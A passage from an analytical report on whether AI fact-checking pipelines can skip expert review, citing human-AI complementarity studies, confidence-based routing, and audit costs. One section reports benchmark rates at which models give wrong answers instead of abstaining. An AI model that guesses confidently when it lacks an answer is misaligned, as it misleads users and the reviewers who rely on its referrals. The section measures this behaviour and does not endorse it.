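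Two later analyses soften the finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. Where people saw AI explanations without such feedback, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the confidence interval includes zero. No study had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Still, a newsroom could easily tell its reviewers which of their decisions later proved wrong.

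In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested human-AI teamwork on fact-checking. They asked crowdworkers and an AI with web search whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. The AI was right on 87.7%, individual crowdworkers on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several crowdworkers on 80.6%.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. When that share was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the crowd's majority vote. On these 280 sentences, the crowd was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

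Review would more easily have done harm on the other 1,638 sentences, where the AI was right about 92% of the time. Even a reviewer who caught all its errors there would have done net harm by overturning more than one in 12 correct verdicts. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the same reviewer could have overturned nearly two thirds of the correct verdicts before doing net harm.

Reviewers' accuracy also depended on what they saw. On the uncertain sentences, crowdworkers improved when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. When they also saw its reasoning and judgement, they did worse than unaided people wherever the AI was wrong. With evidence alone, combined accuracy reached 91.3%, though part of this gain may be practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters brought combined accuracy to 90.3%. The evidence no longer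 helped, and showing the AI's full output with its judgement and confidence made people less accurate.

The sentences had no pictures and the raters weren't professionals, so the percentages won't transfer to a newsroom. Routing also doesn't always work, because it depends on knowing whether to trust the person or the AI on a given case. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gained only 0.4 percentage points from routing because their model was about as confident when wrong as when right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people and the AI made such different mistakes that always choosing the better answer would have beaten either alone by more than ten points, but actual routing added little.

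Human review can help even when the AI outperforms people working alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court files against a list of legal requirements. The AI beat unaided reviewers on every requirement, but reviewers who used it generally did better than either alone and caught most of its mistakes. That task is arguably a good model for checking COVE's seven statements about a picture, but a poor one for deciding whether a caption is misleading.

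Experts disagree with one another on that second kind of question. The fact-checking experts in *NewsBench* reached an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, such as whether the evidence justified the words "most states". An expert who overturns a pipeline's verdict may therefore be applying a different threshold rather than correcting an error. If routinely approving verdicts erodes experts' skill, which is possible but unproven, the balance will shift further towards the machine.

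### Models that guess instead of stopping

Referral depends on a model stopping when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all its answers are wrong.

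In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported guessing rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so the effort setting alone can change how often a model guesses.

The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, was not among the most cautious. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it must have answered about 12% wrongly, somewhat more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A low rate doesn't show competence either, since a model that never answered would score 0%. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

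A pipeline's guessing rate affects how many claims it refers to the expert. Suppose two pipelines each judge 80 of 100 claims correctly. With a guessing rate of 59%, the first would issue about 12 wrong verdicts and refer eight claims. With a rate of 4%, the second would issue about one wrong verdict and refer 19. Both would have the same recall on a benchmark, but only the second would be a candidate for working without approval.

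The test measures what models know from training, but an agent with web search can look things up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, argues that a model still needs knowledge to search for the right thing. The test also doesn't use images. A developer would have to repeat the measurement on image-text claims that have no good evidence online, and count how often the pipeline returns "not enough evidence".

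### Measurements that would justify skipping the expert

A publisher can determine whether AI can fact-check alone for one narrow class of claims, though the general question is too broad to settle. The publisher would first measure the share of the pipeline's approvals in that class that are wrong. Under the cost rule, publishing approvals without review makes sense when that share is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. The table shows how many approvals experts would have to check without finding an error to establish with 95% confidence that the share is below that threshold, at $7.50 a check.

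| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Highest acceptable share of wrong approvals | Checks needed, with no errors | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 29 | about $220 |
| 100 | 1% | about 300 | about $2,250 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about $22,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | about $225,000 |

Auditing the pipeline on everyday rumours is cheap, so a newsroom has little excuse for not doing it. Few organisations could afford to prove that the pipeline is safe for claims that could start a riot, and those claims would have changed before the audit was finished. For rejections, the limit depends instead on how much harm a false alarm would do.

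The auditors should trace each claim without seeing the pipeline's verdict, which would sway them. Two should judge each claim and a third should settle disagreements, the method *NewsBench* used for its test labels. The sample has to come from the posts the pipeline will face, including honest ones, and the audit should report what share of the sample was false.

A low error rate doesn't show that review is useless, so the publisher also needs a comparison. It could randomly assign incoming claims either to the pipeline alone or to the pipeline plus an expert who has as much time as a real shift allows. Independent experts would then trace a sample from both groups. If errors in the reviewed verdicts do no less harm, or do less only because the verdicts arrive after most readers have moved on, the expert's time would be better spent on other work. None of the studies described here has made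 this comparison for image-text claims.

Tests of the pipeline should also include people who reword a false claim until it passes. Caulfield's agent ran once, on photos that nobody had designed specifically to fool it.

Permission to publish should also lapse if results worsen. X offers a working example. A new AI writer must first submit 50 drafts that pass automatic checks, such as a requirement that at least 95% have working links. Its daily limit then depends on its record. If helpful ratings exceed unhelpful ones by 10% of its recent notes, it may publish 50 notes a day, and at 20% it may publish 500. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published a note for rating. Miller and colleagues tie the limit to ratings, but a fact-checker would need to tie it to audited accuracy.

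The easiest class to approve would probably be photos that are older than the event in their caption. The pipeline could publish a narrow statement, such as "this photo was online in May 2013", with a link. It could mistake a similar photo for the same one or rely on a page with a false date, but an auditor can check for both errors in a minute or two. The hardest would be a "true" label on a new photo from a riot, because a wrong approval could get someone hurt and the audit would need tens of thousands of checks.
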